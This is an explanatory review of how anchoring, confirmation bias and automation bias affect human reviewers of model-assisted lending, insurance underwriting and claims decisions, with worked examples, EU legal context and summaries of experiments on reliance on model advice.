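# Anchoring and confirmation bias in human review of model-assisted credit and insurance decisions

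## What a human reviewer does with a referred case

Banks and insurers often run an application or a claim through a model first. The model, which may be a statistical formula or a list of rules, turns facts about the customer into a score, a price or a recommendation (the model output). Clear cases receive an automatic approval or decline. The rest go to a person, which is called referral. The reviewer, who decides these cases, may be a loan officer, an underwriter (who decides whether an insurer takes on a risk, and at what price), a claims handler or, in health insurance, a doctor or nurse.

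The reviewer usually sees the model's output before deciding. A number seen early can pull a judgement towards it by more than its value as evidence justifies, which psychologists call anchoring. A first impression can also determine which documents the reviewer opens and how much weight each one gets, which is a form of confirmation bias. But a reviewer who moves towards an accurate score is often doing the job well, and much of the research tries to distinguish this from bias.

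### How a case reaches a person

In consumer lending, the model typically estimates the probability that the borrower will default, and the lender sets two cut-offs. The lender approves applications below the lower cut-off, declines those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Under separate rules, it also refers applications when the amount exceeds a limit, a document is missing, or something in the data suggests fraud.

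*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions on consumer loans of up to about one million euros in Germany. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and later interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. In the process it describes, the bank combines its own records of income, spending and account history with an outside credit score, usually from the agency SCHUFA, and the result appears as a traffic light. Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, red that they should reject it, and yellow that the system has reached no clear result. In yellow cases, the loan officer brings in a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. According to the interviewees, these systems applied rules set by management and did not use machine learning. Staff who worked closely with them still spoke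 of "AI", and some experts overestimated what the systems could do.

Small-business lending follows the same pattern, but people usually play a larger part. The model uses company accounts, bank transactions and often the owner's personal credit file, and loans above a modest size tend to go to a credit officer whatever the score. In life insurance, software checks the answers on the application form, accepts healthy applicants at the standard price and refers those who report a serious illness or want unusually large cover. In commercial insurance, the model more often proposes a price, and the underwriter decides whether to charge it. Claims systems tend to pay small, well-documented claims automatically and leave most refusals to people. Claims with a high fraud score, a large sum or an unclear cause of loss go to a handler.

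Some hard cases never reach a reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that an automated system will refer every case it cannot handle. It notes that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built in a way to escalate the case. In the German banks, some cases reached a person only because front-desk staff noticed that the facts did not fit the input form and started a manual process.

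### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Public information about lenders' internal processes is incomplete, and screen layouts differ, but the contents are fairly standard. The customer's name, the product, the amount and the reason for referral appear at the top. The model output comes next, often in colour. Some systems add an explanation that lists the inputs behind the output and the direction of each one's effect. Further down, or behind tabs, are the data fields, colleagues' notes, earlier decisions about the same customer and last year's terms. The documents (payslips, accounts, medical reports, photographs) tend to come last, because they take the longest to read. All this surrounding material is the case context, which also includes the cases the reviewer saw just before.

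When the layout shows the model's conclusion before the evidence for it, the reviewer may never form a judgement independent of the model's.

Reviewers also differ in how much authority they have to act on what they find. HIIG distinguishes between people who can review a prepared decision in full, people who can only make changes to it, and people who must follow fixed criteria. The German risk analysts had wide latitude and could approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. Either would be an override, meaning a final decision that differs from the model's recommendation. However, the EDPS notes that people hesitate to overrule a system when they fear the consequences of being wrong or feel less expert than the system appears to be.

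### Two referred cases

A business adviser at a German bank told Züger and colleagues about a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap. The rating system could not take this into account and recorded him as having no income. The loan example below is based on this case, but its figures are fictitious. The insurance claim beside it is entirely fictitious.

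| | The severance loan | The water claim |
|---|---|---|
| Request | €20,000 over five years for a new heating system, about €390 a month | €8,400 for a kitchen floor and cabinets after a leak |
| Reason for referral | Score in the uncertain band; no income from work | Fraud score above the limit |
| Model output | 14% probability of default; recommendation: decline | Fraud score of 71 out of 100; proposed payment of €5,200 |
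| Explanation | Income of zero; two late card payments | Customer raised the cover seven weeks before the claim |
| Notes and history | Front-desk note: customer for twenty years | Call note: customer vague about the date; one earlier claim |
| Documents | €45,000 of severance pay in the bank; letter confirming a pension of €2,300 a month | Photo of a stained floor; plumber's report of a joint that gave way suddenly; policy that excludes slow leaks |

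The loan application looks fairly strong when the whole file is read. The couple spend €1,800 a month more than the wife earns, so with the instalment they need about €2,190 a month from other money. Ten months of that take €21,900 out of the €45,000, and after that the pension covers the gap. The late card payments are still a small but real warning sign. The claim depends on whether the joint failed suddenly or had dripped for months, and the stain in the photo is consistent with either.

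### Four biases, shown on the loan

Suppose the lender earns €1,000 if the couple repay and loses €9,000 if they default. Its expected gain equals its expected loss at a default probability of 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%, so it breaks even there. Suppose also that a reviewer who read only the documents would estimate the couple's risk of default at 6% and therefore approve the loan.

Anchoring occurs when a value seen beforehand pulls a judgement towards it by more than the value justifies as evidence. The reviewer sees the 14% first, reads the same documents and settles on 11%, which moves the loan past the break-even line, so the reviewer declines it. Some of the shift towards 14% may be sensible rather than bias, because the model has compared the couple's card payments with those of many other borrowers and the reviewer has not. But most of the score may rest on an income of zero,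 which the pension letter explains. If the reviewer still gives that part of the score full weight, the estimate has moved too far towards 14%.

Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. A reviewer who thinks the couple are a bad risk opens the card statements, finds the late payments and stops before reaching the pension letter. Another reviewer, persuaded by the front-desk note, reads the late payments as an oversight in a busy month. The belief can come from the model, a colleague's note or the reviewer's own past. One adviser told Züger and colleagues that a sound application can fail because someone in the credit department remembers a default in the same industry. The anecdote is second-hand and comes from a man whose customer lost out, but it shows a belief that did not come from a model influencing a decision.

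In its strict sense, which is narrower than everyday use, automation bias means following an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Here the reviewer reads the pension letter, sees that the income field is misleading, and declines anyway because the system recommends it. The EDPS uses the term more broadly, to include how a system's output frames the choices and nudges people towards a conclusion. Under that definition, anchoring on a score would also count as automation bias, and the term would no longer distinguish a reviewer who never found the contrary evidence from one who found it but followed the system anyway.

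In algorithm aversion, the reviewer makes the opposite error and gives a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who remembers the system getting an earlier pensioner's case wrong might ignore the 14%, including the late payments it reflects, and approve at 6%.

The bank's records would not reveal much of this. A decline that agrees with the model could result from anchoring, automation bias, a one-sided search of the file, or a careful review that found good reason to agree. An override could come from a reviewer who is averse to the model or from one who has carefully worked through the couple's budget. Interviews are limited because they rely on people's accounts of their own work. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the German interview study, reports that staff with poor technical knowledge risk either accepting recommendations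 uncritically or questioning them too much. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much a score changed a decision, or compare decisions with later defaults.

### Two errors, and why referred cases are hard

A reviewer can go wrong by refusing a sound case (a wrongful decline) or by accepting a case that later fails (a bad approval). On the water claim, a wrongful decline would mean refusing a household whose pipe really burst, and a bad approval would mean paying for a slow leak that the policy excludes.

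Lenders are much more likely to notice a bad approval than a wrongful decline. A bad approval appears in the accounts as a default, with a reviewer's name on the file, but nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid unless the applicant complains or another lender takes them on. Incentives can widen this gap. Züger and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be more cautious when their bonuses depend on accurate forecasts rather than loan volume, and less willing to depart from the recommendation when they fear serious consequences for single mistakes.

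A single outcome, even a default, can't show whether a reviewer judges well, because that only becomes clear over many cases. If the 14% default estimate is exactly right, 86 of every 100 such couples will repay, but the lender will still lose €40,000 by approving all 100. Declining them all avoids that loss but turns away 86 households that would have repaid.

Referred cases are also harder than average, because referral selects them for difficulty. A loan with a 1% risk of default brings an expected gain of €900 and one with a 40% risk an expected loss of €3,000, so the model can be some way off in either estimate without giving the wrong advice. At 14% the expected loss is €400, and an error of five percentage points reverses it. Cases that arrive because a form could not hold the facts are worse still, since the model has scored a different situation from the one in the documents. (Size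 is an exception: a very large loan may be quite easy to judge, and goes to a person only because a mistake would be expensive.)

A model can be much less accurate on the claims referred to a handler than on claims overall. For example, a claims model might make the right recommendation on 900 of 1,000 claims. If 800 of those claims are simple and the model is right on 97% of them, or 776, then it is right on only 124 of the 200 claims that go to a handler, or 62%. A handler who has heard that the model is "90% accurate" will trust it too much on these claims. But a handler who sees only the hard 200 may conclude that the model is poor in general, even though 62% could still be better than the handler would manage alone.

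### Why the law keeps a person in the process

Human review is needed partly because some cases, such as the severance payment or those of parents on leave, lie outside what the system can represent. Züger and colleagues propose a "special case handling role" for the staff who recognise such cases. In Europe, the other reasons for human review are largely legal.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

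That leaves open how much a human has to contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case involving a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. They held that where a lender draws strongly on a score, so that the score plays a determining role, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Züger and colleagues take the ruling to mean that a process in which a person merely accepts a recommendation remains automated. The judgment does not go quite so far, since it concerns the agency's score and not the conduct of bank staff. Still, its reasoning makes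 the legal position depend partly on a psychological fact: how heavily the people who receive a score rely on it. The EDPS, which offers no legal interpretation, draws a similar practical conclusion that where people rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone.

The European Commission has proposed a revision to Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) reads this as turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, which could reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that a compromise text from the Council, where the member governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), the revised Consumer Credit Directive separately entitles a borrower whose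 assessment involved automated processing to human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly and disregard it where necessary. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. This is a modest requirement, and experiments would have to show whether such awareness changes decisions.

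The Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores, except systems used to detect financial fraud. It also covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. It does not cover loans to companies, home or motor insurance, or claims handling as such, so it includes the severance loan but not the water claim. The loan might still fall outside the Act if the bank's system only carries out rules that people wrote, because a recital excludes such systems from the Act's definition of AI. The GDPR still applies to those systems.

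These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The rules apply to a private lender's or insurer's system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

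## Theory: when following the model is a bias and when it is sound judgement

The AI Act warns against relying too much on a system, which implies that some amount of reliance is right. Psychology offers several explanations of why a number on a screen pulls a reviewer's judgement towards it, but none of them gives the right amount. Statistics shows how far a reviewer should move towards a second estimate of known accuracy, and anchoring is any further pull towards that estimate.

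### How a number pulls a judgement

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little.

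The initial value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. In the same paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so the students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then raised their estimate too little from there.

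According to *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006), people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start at 0°C, know that this is too high, and stop at the warm end of the plausible range. But Epley and Gilovich's earlier paper, *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, found signs of adjustment only when people came up with the starting value themselves, whereas a model output is supplied to them. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* argues that people adjust from supplied values too, but that this is hard to detect when they are unsure which way to adjust.

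Supplied values are also often plausible. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), cite an experiment in which suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All of these prices were believable, as is a 14% probability of default, so the idea that people adjust a supplied value until it is believable does not explain much in either case.

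Strack and Mussweiler proposed that anchoring works through selective retrieval. To compare a quantity with an anchor, people first consider whether the two might be equal, which brings to mind facts consistent with that possibility. Those facts then come to mind more easily when people make their own estimate. To test this, they asked 32 students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, or a similar question about Cologne Cathedral, and then asked for an estimate of the same dimension or a different one. Estimates of the same dimension were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. For a different dimension, such as width after height, the gap was only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension should have made little difference.

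That sample was small, but *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) reports a related pattern in three experiments with about 600 people each. In one of them, participants who first compared New York's average annual temperature with 102°F gave higher estimates for winter than a control group did (35°F against 30°F), but not for summer. On the selective-retrieval account, the comparison brings hot summer days to mind, and people asked about summer would have thought of those anyway.

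Newer evidence counts against simple versions of both accounts. If people need time to adjust, a time limit should strengthen anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. The first study was an imperfect test, because participants with a time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried. The paper also regards selective retrieval as refuted, citing Bahník (2021) among others. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat parts of Epley and Gilovich's 2006 work. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers another explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme.

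The anchoring effect is therefore much better established than any explanation of it. The explanation matters to a lender choosing a remedy. Extra time should help if reviewers stop adjusting too early, while a prompt to look for contrary facts should help if they mainly recall facts that support the anchor.

### From an anchor to confirmation bias

Selectively retrieving evidence that fits an anchor would turn anchoring into confirmation bias. *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger, 2000) describes people as first testing the hypothesis that the starting value is correct, typically in a way that favours confirmation. On the severance loan, a reviewer who sees the 14% wonders what would make the couple that risky and checks the card statements rather than the pension letter, despite having had no opinion of the couple beforehand.

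The definition in Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) mentions only how people seek and interpret evidence. But his review also covers memory, and some later definitions, such as the one in FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, explicitly include recall. Confirmation bias therefore has three forms: biased search, biased interpretation and biased memory. Nickerson uses the term for unwitting selectivity, which can occur even when people have no stake in the answer, so a reviewer with no financial or personal interest in a decision is still susceptible.

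The classic study of how people search for evidence is Peter Wason's number task, from 1960. Participants saw the triplet 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind it by proposing other triplets and hearing whether these fitted. People who suspected a rule of successive even numbers mostly proposed more even numbers. If the true rule was any three increasing numbers, every such proposal fitted, and the answers never showed them that they were wrong. Nickerson describes an experiment on interpretation by Darley and Gross (1983), who showed two groups the same video of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed she came from a privileged background rated her ability above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a disadvantaged one rated it below. He also cites work on memory by Kuhn (1989), whose participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than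 it had.

A related mistake is to ask only whether evidence fits one's hypothesis. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In the water claim, the call note describes the customer as vague about the date. Suppose 60% of dishonest claimants and 50% of honest ones are vague about dates. The ratio is then 1.2, and a 10% suspicion of fraud should rise only to about 12%. A handler who considers only the 60% will suspect fraud far more than the note justifies.

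The order in which people see evidence also affects their judgement. Nickerson reports an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme (1967) in which people drew coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was balanced by the end. Participants still tended to prefer the urn that the early draws had favoured. Showing reviewers the model's score before the other evidence gives the score the same advantage.

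A biased search is hard to identify from behaviour alone. Wetherick objected in 1962 that someone who proposes 3-5-7 in Wason's task may be trying to confirm the rule "numbers increasing by two" or to eliminate the rule "even numbers". Similarly, a reviewer who opens the card statements first may be trying to confirm the model's decline or to check whether the main reason given for it is true.

### How much weight a model deserves

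Researchers measure the influence of a model output by asking for an estimate, showing the output and asking again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (model output − own estimate)

Suppose a reviewer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, then sees a model estimate of 40% and settles on 34%. The reviewer has given the model's estimate a weight of (34 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.8. Whether this much deference is a mistake depends on how accurate both estimates are.

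Let σh be the typical error of the human's own estimates and σm that of the model's (strictly, the standard deviations of the errors). Assume that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. If the final estimate gives the model a weight of w and the reviewer 1 − w, its average squared error is

w²σm² + (1 − w)²σh²

A larger w brings in more of the model's error and removes some of the human's. The total is smallest where wσm² = (1 − w)σh², which gives

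best weight = σh² / (σh² + σm²)

If the reviewer is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the model by 5, the best weight on the model's estimate is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. The reviewer who moved from 10% to 34% gave the model this weight. If both are typically wrong by 10 points, the best weight is 0.5 and the final estimate should have been 25%, so 34% is 9 points too high. Even this biased use of the model would be better than ignoring it, because a weight of 0.8 reduces the reviewer's typical error from 10 points to about 8.2.

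The formula can also be applied to the severance loan, where the reviewer's own estimate was 6%, the model's was 14% and the final estimate was 11%. The reviewer therefore gave the model a weight of 0.625, which is correct if the reviewer's typical error is about 1.3 times the model's. A weight of 0.5 would give an estimate of 10%, the lender's break-even point, so any greater weight leads to a decline. But the formula assumes that the model is not systematically wrong about couples like this one. A score that treats a severance payment as zero income is probably wrong in this way, and the best remedy is to correct the income field and run the score again.

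Studies usually find that people adjust their estimates too little in response to other people's advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the mean weight on advice commonly found at 0.2 to 0.3, and Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. A weight of 0.2 would be right for an adviser whose typical error is twice one's own. Researchers call giving advice less than its best weight "egocentric discounting". According to *Context of advice*, people can combine estimates accurately when none of them is their own, so the discounting does not reflect a general inability to combine estimates.

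An average weight can hide very different behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu treat each response as a choice between ignoring the advice, adopting it completely and compromising. If eight out of ten reviewers copy the model and two ignore it, the average weight is 0.8, although no reviewer has combined the two estimates. If the reviewers' own estimates have a typical error of 10 points and the model's 5, this group's typical error is about 6.3 points, against 4.5 if everyone had used a weight of 0.8. The measure also becomes erratic when the two estimates are close. For example, a reviewer who starts at 10%, sees a model estimate of 11% and ends at 13% has a weight of 3.

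### When the reviewer repeats the model's mistakes

Reviewers and models often work from the same information, so their errors are rarely independent. If the income field is wrong and both rely on it, both will be wrong in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they move together perfectly. The average squared error then gains the term 2w(1 − w)ρσhσm, and the best weight becomes

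(σh² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm)

If the reviewer's typical error is 10 points, the model's is 5, and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, the optimal weight on the model's estimate is (100 − 25) / (125 − 50), or 1.0. The reviewer should adopt the model's estimate unchanged, because a less accurate reading of the same inputs, with many of the same errors, adds nothing. If the errors were independent, combining the two estimates would reduce the typical error from 5 points to about 4.5.

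| Reviewer's typical error (points) | Model's typical error (points) | Correlation | Best weight on the model | Best final estimate (own 10%, model 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 40% |

A reviewer is therefore most useful when considering information the model did not use, such as the pension letter. Rechecking the credit score, however carefully, adds much less because the model has already used it.

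The correlation also depends on what the reviewer sees first. If the score influences which documents a reviewer opens and how they read them, the reviewer's judgement already contains part of the model's error. The reviewer may then count the score twice by treating it and their own judgement as two independent opinions that agree.

### How a lean survives contrary documents

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models how such misreading affects beliefs. In the model, a person uses a series of signals to judge which of two hypotheses is true. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, there is a fixed chance that they misread it as support. They don't notice these errors, and otherwise revise their beliefs correctly.

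Suppose a reviewer is judging whether an applicant is sound or unsound, and each document points the right way 70% of the time. The applicant is sound, but the reviewer leans towards decline and misreads half of the documents that favour approval as favouring decline. The reviewer correctly reads 30% of the documents as favouring decline and misreads another 35% (half of the remaining 70%), so 65% seem to support declining a sound applicant.

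Reading more documents then makes the reviewer's judgement worse. Each document that seems to favour decline multiplies the reviewer's odds that the applicant is unsound by 70/30, or about 2.3, and each one that seems to favour approval divides them by the same factor. If 20 documents seem to split 13 to 7 in favour of decline, a reviewer who began at even odds becomes more than 99% sure that the applicant is unsound. With documents of this quality, misreading about 29% of those that favour approval is enough to make most of a sound applicant's file look unfavourable.

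The misreading also makes reviewers overconfident when they are right. Of an unsound applicant's documents, 70% favour decline, and a reviewer who already leans towards decline misreads half of the other 30%, so 85% seem to favour it. For a sound applicant, the share is 65%. A document that seems to favour decline is therefore only 85/65, or about 1.3, times as likely for an unsound applicant as for a sound one, but the reviewer still treats it as 2.3 times as likely. After two such documents, the first read before the reviewer leaned either way, the reviewer is 84% sure that the applicant is unsound, when 75% would be correct.

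This example also shows Rabin and Schrag's result that the favoured hypothesis may be more likely wrong than right. Suppose the first three documents seem to favour decline and the next two approval. The reviewer counts three against two and puts the chance of an unsound applicant at 70%. Someone who knew about the misreading would put it at 42%. The two documents that seemed to favour approval deserve full weight, because a reviewer who leans towards decline misreads documents only as favouring decline. The second and third deserve less, because the reviewer already leaned towards decline and may have misread them.

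The model assumes that every document is equally easy to misread, but documents in real files vary. A confirmed pension of €2,300 a month is hard to read as a reason to decline. The photo of the stained floor is ambiguous, so a handler's existing opinion has more influence on how they interpret it.

### Collins's objection

Jason Collins argues that much of what researchers label anchoring on AI advice is ordinary use of information. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), he criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people had varying amounts of time to accept or reject a model's prediction. The experimenters had told participants that the model was 85% accurate, well above its real accuracy in the main task. Collins says that participants had reason to begin with a strong belief in the model, and that its prediction is better understood as a prior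 (a starting belief to revise with new evidence) than as an anchor. Agreement with the model also could not show whether participants started from its answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

A reviewer who has good reason to follow a model will also follow it when it is wrong. Suppose the claims handler from earlier, who has heard that the model is 90% accurate, is right on 65% of referred claims when working alone. If the choice is simply to pay or refuse and their errors are independent, the handler should expect the model to be right in about 83% of their disagreements and should defer each time. But the model is right on only 62% of referred claims, so it is right in just 47% of those disagreements. Deferring therefore makes the handler less accurate, even though the handler reasoned correctly from a misleading figure. Giving the handler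 the model's accuracy on referred claims would fix this, but a warning about anchoring would not.

Collins goes further and says that anchors are typically too weak. His evidence includes data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which accuracy stayed about the same when participants could make only small adjustments to a model's forecasts, and fell when they could change ten of the forecasts more freely. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

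The second claim is less convincing for referred cases, where the model is weaker and reviewers often have documents it never used. The meta-analytic result also has more than one possible explanation, because a team can lose accuracy by ignoring good outputs, following bad ones, or doing both in different cases. It is harder to dismiss the first claim, that the rate at which reviewers agree with a model can't show bias without a standard for how often they should agree.

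To tell whether following the model is a bias or sound judgement, a study must find out what reviewers would have concluded without the model's output. Researchers can ask reviewers for their own estimates before showing them the output, or randomly assign some reviewers to work without the model. If reviewers give their own estimates first, however, they can anchor on those numbers too. Tversky and Kahneman thought this kind of anchoring partly explained why people's estimated ranges, which should have contained the true value 98% of the time, missed it about 30% of the time.

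To compare the weight reviewers give the model with the best weight, researchers must also measure how accurate the reviewers and the model are on the same kind of cases, how far their errors overlap, and what the reviewers could have learned about the model's accuracy. This is difficult in lending outside the laboratory, because declined applications have no outcome to check.

Researchers can also test for bias without calculating a best weight. They can give every reviewer the same score and documents, and randomly vary whether the score or the documents come first. A random order carries no information about the applicant, so if reviewers know the order is random, a systematic difference between the groups' final estimates shows a bias. Recording which documents reviewers open and how they rate each one would help show whether the difference came from which documents they chose to open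 or how they interpreted them.

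## Experiments on how a model's output pulls the reviewer's judgement

Many experiments on AI assistance show only that people agree with an output more often under some conditions than others, not what they would have concluded without the model. The participants in the main experiments were online workers, doctors and university staff rather than loan officers or underwriters, so the results apply to referred cases only as far as the tasks are similar.

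### More time to reject a wrong prediction

The experiment that Collins criticises comes from *Deciding Fast and Slow*, by Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020; published in a journal in 2022). It tested whether extra time helps people reject a wrong prediction. The participants, 47 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. They first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers claimed that the model was 85% accurate, which was true for these practice students, but it was right for only 66.5% of new ones.

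In the main task, participants saw the model's prediction next to the facts for 36 students. For eight of them, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and could not move on early. They disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and with 67% when they had 25. Disagreement rose by about one percentage point per extra second. This trend was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

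On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the model about 10% of the time, however long they had. The predictions shown were right for 21 of the 36 students (58.3%), so the model must have been wrong about seven of these 28. Even if every disagreement was about one of those seven, participants caught fewer than half of the model's natural mistakes. A reversed prediction contradicts the facts on the screen, but a model often makes natural mistakes because those facts are misleading. Extra time would therefore probably help reviewers less with a real model's errors than the 19-point increase suggests.

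Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by the rate of agreement with the model. In their formula, a person multiplies the odds suggested by the facts by the odds suggested by the model's prediction, and an anchored person raises the model's odds to a power greater than 1. Agreement rises with that power, but also with how accurate people believe the model to be. Suppose the facts favour a pass by 3 to 1 and the model predicts a fail. If the model is right 85% of the time, its prediction favours a fail by about 5.7 to 1, so a person who weighs everything correctly will agree with it. If it is right 66.5% of the time, its prediction favours a fail by only about 2 to 1, and the same person should predict a pass. A participant who believed the researchers' figure of 85% when the true accuracy was 66.5% would therefore look anchored, with a power of about 2.5, to anyone who assumed the true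 accuracy.

The first experiment had no group that worked without the model and did not ask participants for their own estimates, so more time may simply have let them read more of the facts. That explanation fits the four studies by Röseler and colleagues, which found no effect of time limits on ordinary anchoring.

The second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group that never saw the model's predictions. The researchers also withheld three of the ten facts from the model, so participants had information it lacked, as a loan officer does after reading the pension letter. The model's confidence was high for half of the 40 students and low for the other half. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction and 10 for each high-confidence one. Another had the same times and also saw each prediction labelled as low or high confidence. Of two comparison groups, one had a fixed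 17.5 seconds per prediction, and the other had times that varied at random around the same average.

Seeing a wrong prediction made people much less accurate. When the model was unsure and wrong, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, while those who had the same 25 seconds but saw the prediction were right only 37.5%. The group with a fixed time scored 36.4%, so extra time by itself made almost no difference. Adding the confidence label raised accuracy to 43.8%, but no group saw the label without the changes in timing, so it is unclear whether the label alone would have helped.

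Across all students, however, every group was right 61% to 62% of the time, about the same as people alone (61.9%) or the model alone (60%). Participants' gains from following the model's correct predictions offset their losses from following its mistakes. This can happen when people rely heavily on a model that is about as accurate as they are. Participants still missed an opportunity, because they could have beaten the model by using their three extra facts well. They had less chance of doing so where the model was confident and wrong, because people working alone shared most of those errors and were right about only 29.8% of those students.

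### Raising and lowering a risk score

Researchers can measure a model's influence more directly by changing its output and keeping the rest of the case the same. Two experiments from 2019 did this with COMPAS, software that many American state courts use to score the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In the first, 225 online workers judged 40 real defendants from Florida. Those who saw the genuine score were right 51.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software was right 65.0% of the time, so participants could have gained about 11 percentage points by copying it. A written warning about possible racial bias in the scores made no significant difference.

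In the second experiment, one group saw every score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within the limits of a ten-point scale. Participants' average risk rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The two versions of a score differed by at most six points, so the difference in average ratings was at least a third of the average difference in scores.

Because the defendants were the same, the scores must have caused the difference. But a weight of one third is not obviously too much for a score that predicts better than the people using it, and participants could not have known that the researchers had altered it. Participants may also have used the scores to learn what a 4 or a 7 means on an unfamiliar scale, which would shift their ratings without changing their opinion of a defendant. A credit officer who has to enter a risk grade on the model's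 own scale could do the same.

### First impressions of a system

Reviewers see many outputs from the same system, so they may also anchor on their early impression of how good it is. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

In an experiment with 2,784 online workers, Beck and colleagues found no effect of early errors on how workers judged an AI's later output. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse-gas emissions figure given with each table was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as extracted by an AI. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Four of the remaining seven were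 wrong for everyone. Both groups accepted and rejected the last seven figures at almost the same rates.

Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already had firm opinions about AI or checked every figure afresh. Checking was easy because the table was on the same screen. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but this did little harm to their accuracy in this experiment because four of the seven figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%. The same suspicion would reduce accuracy more with a system that is usually right.

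Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers did, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A lender creates a similar incentive if it requires a written justification for overriding the model but not for agreeing with it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect.

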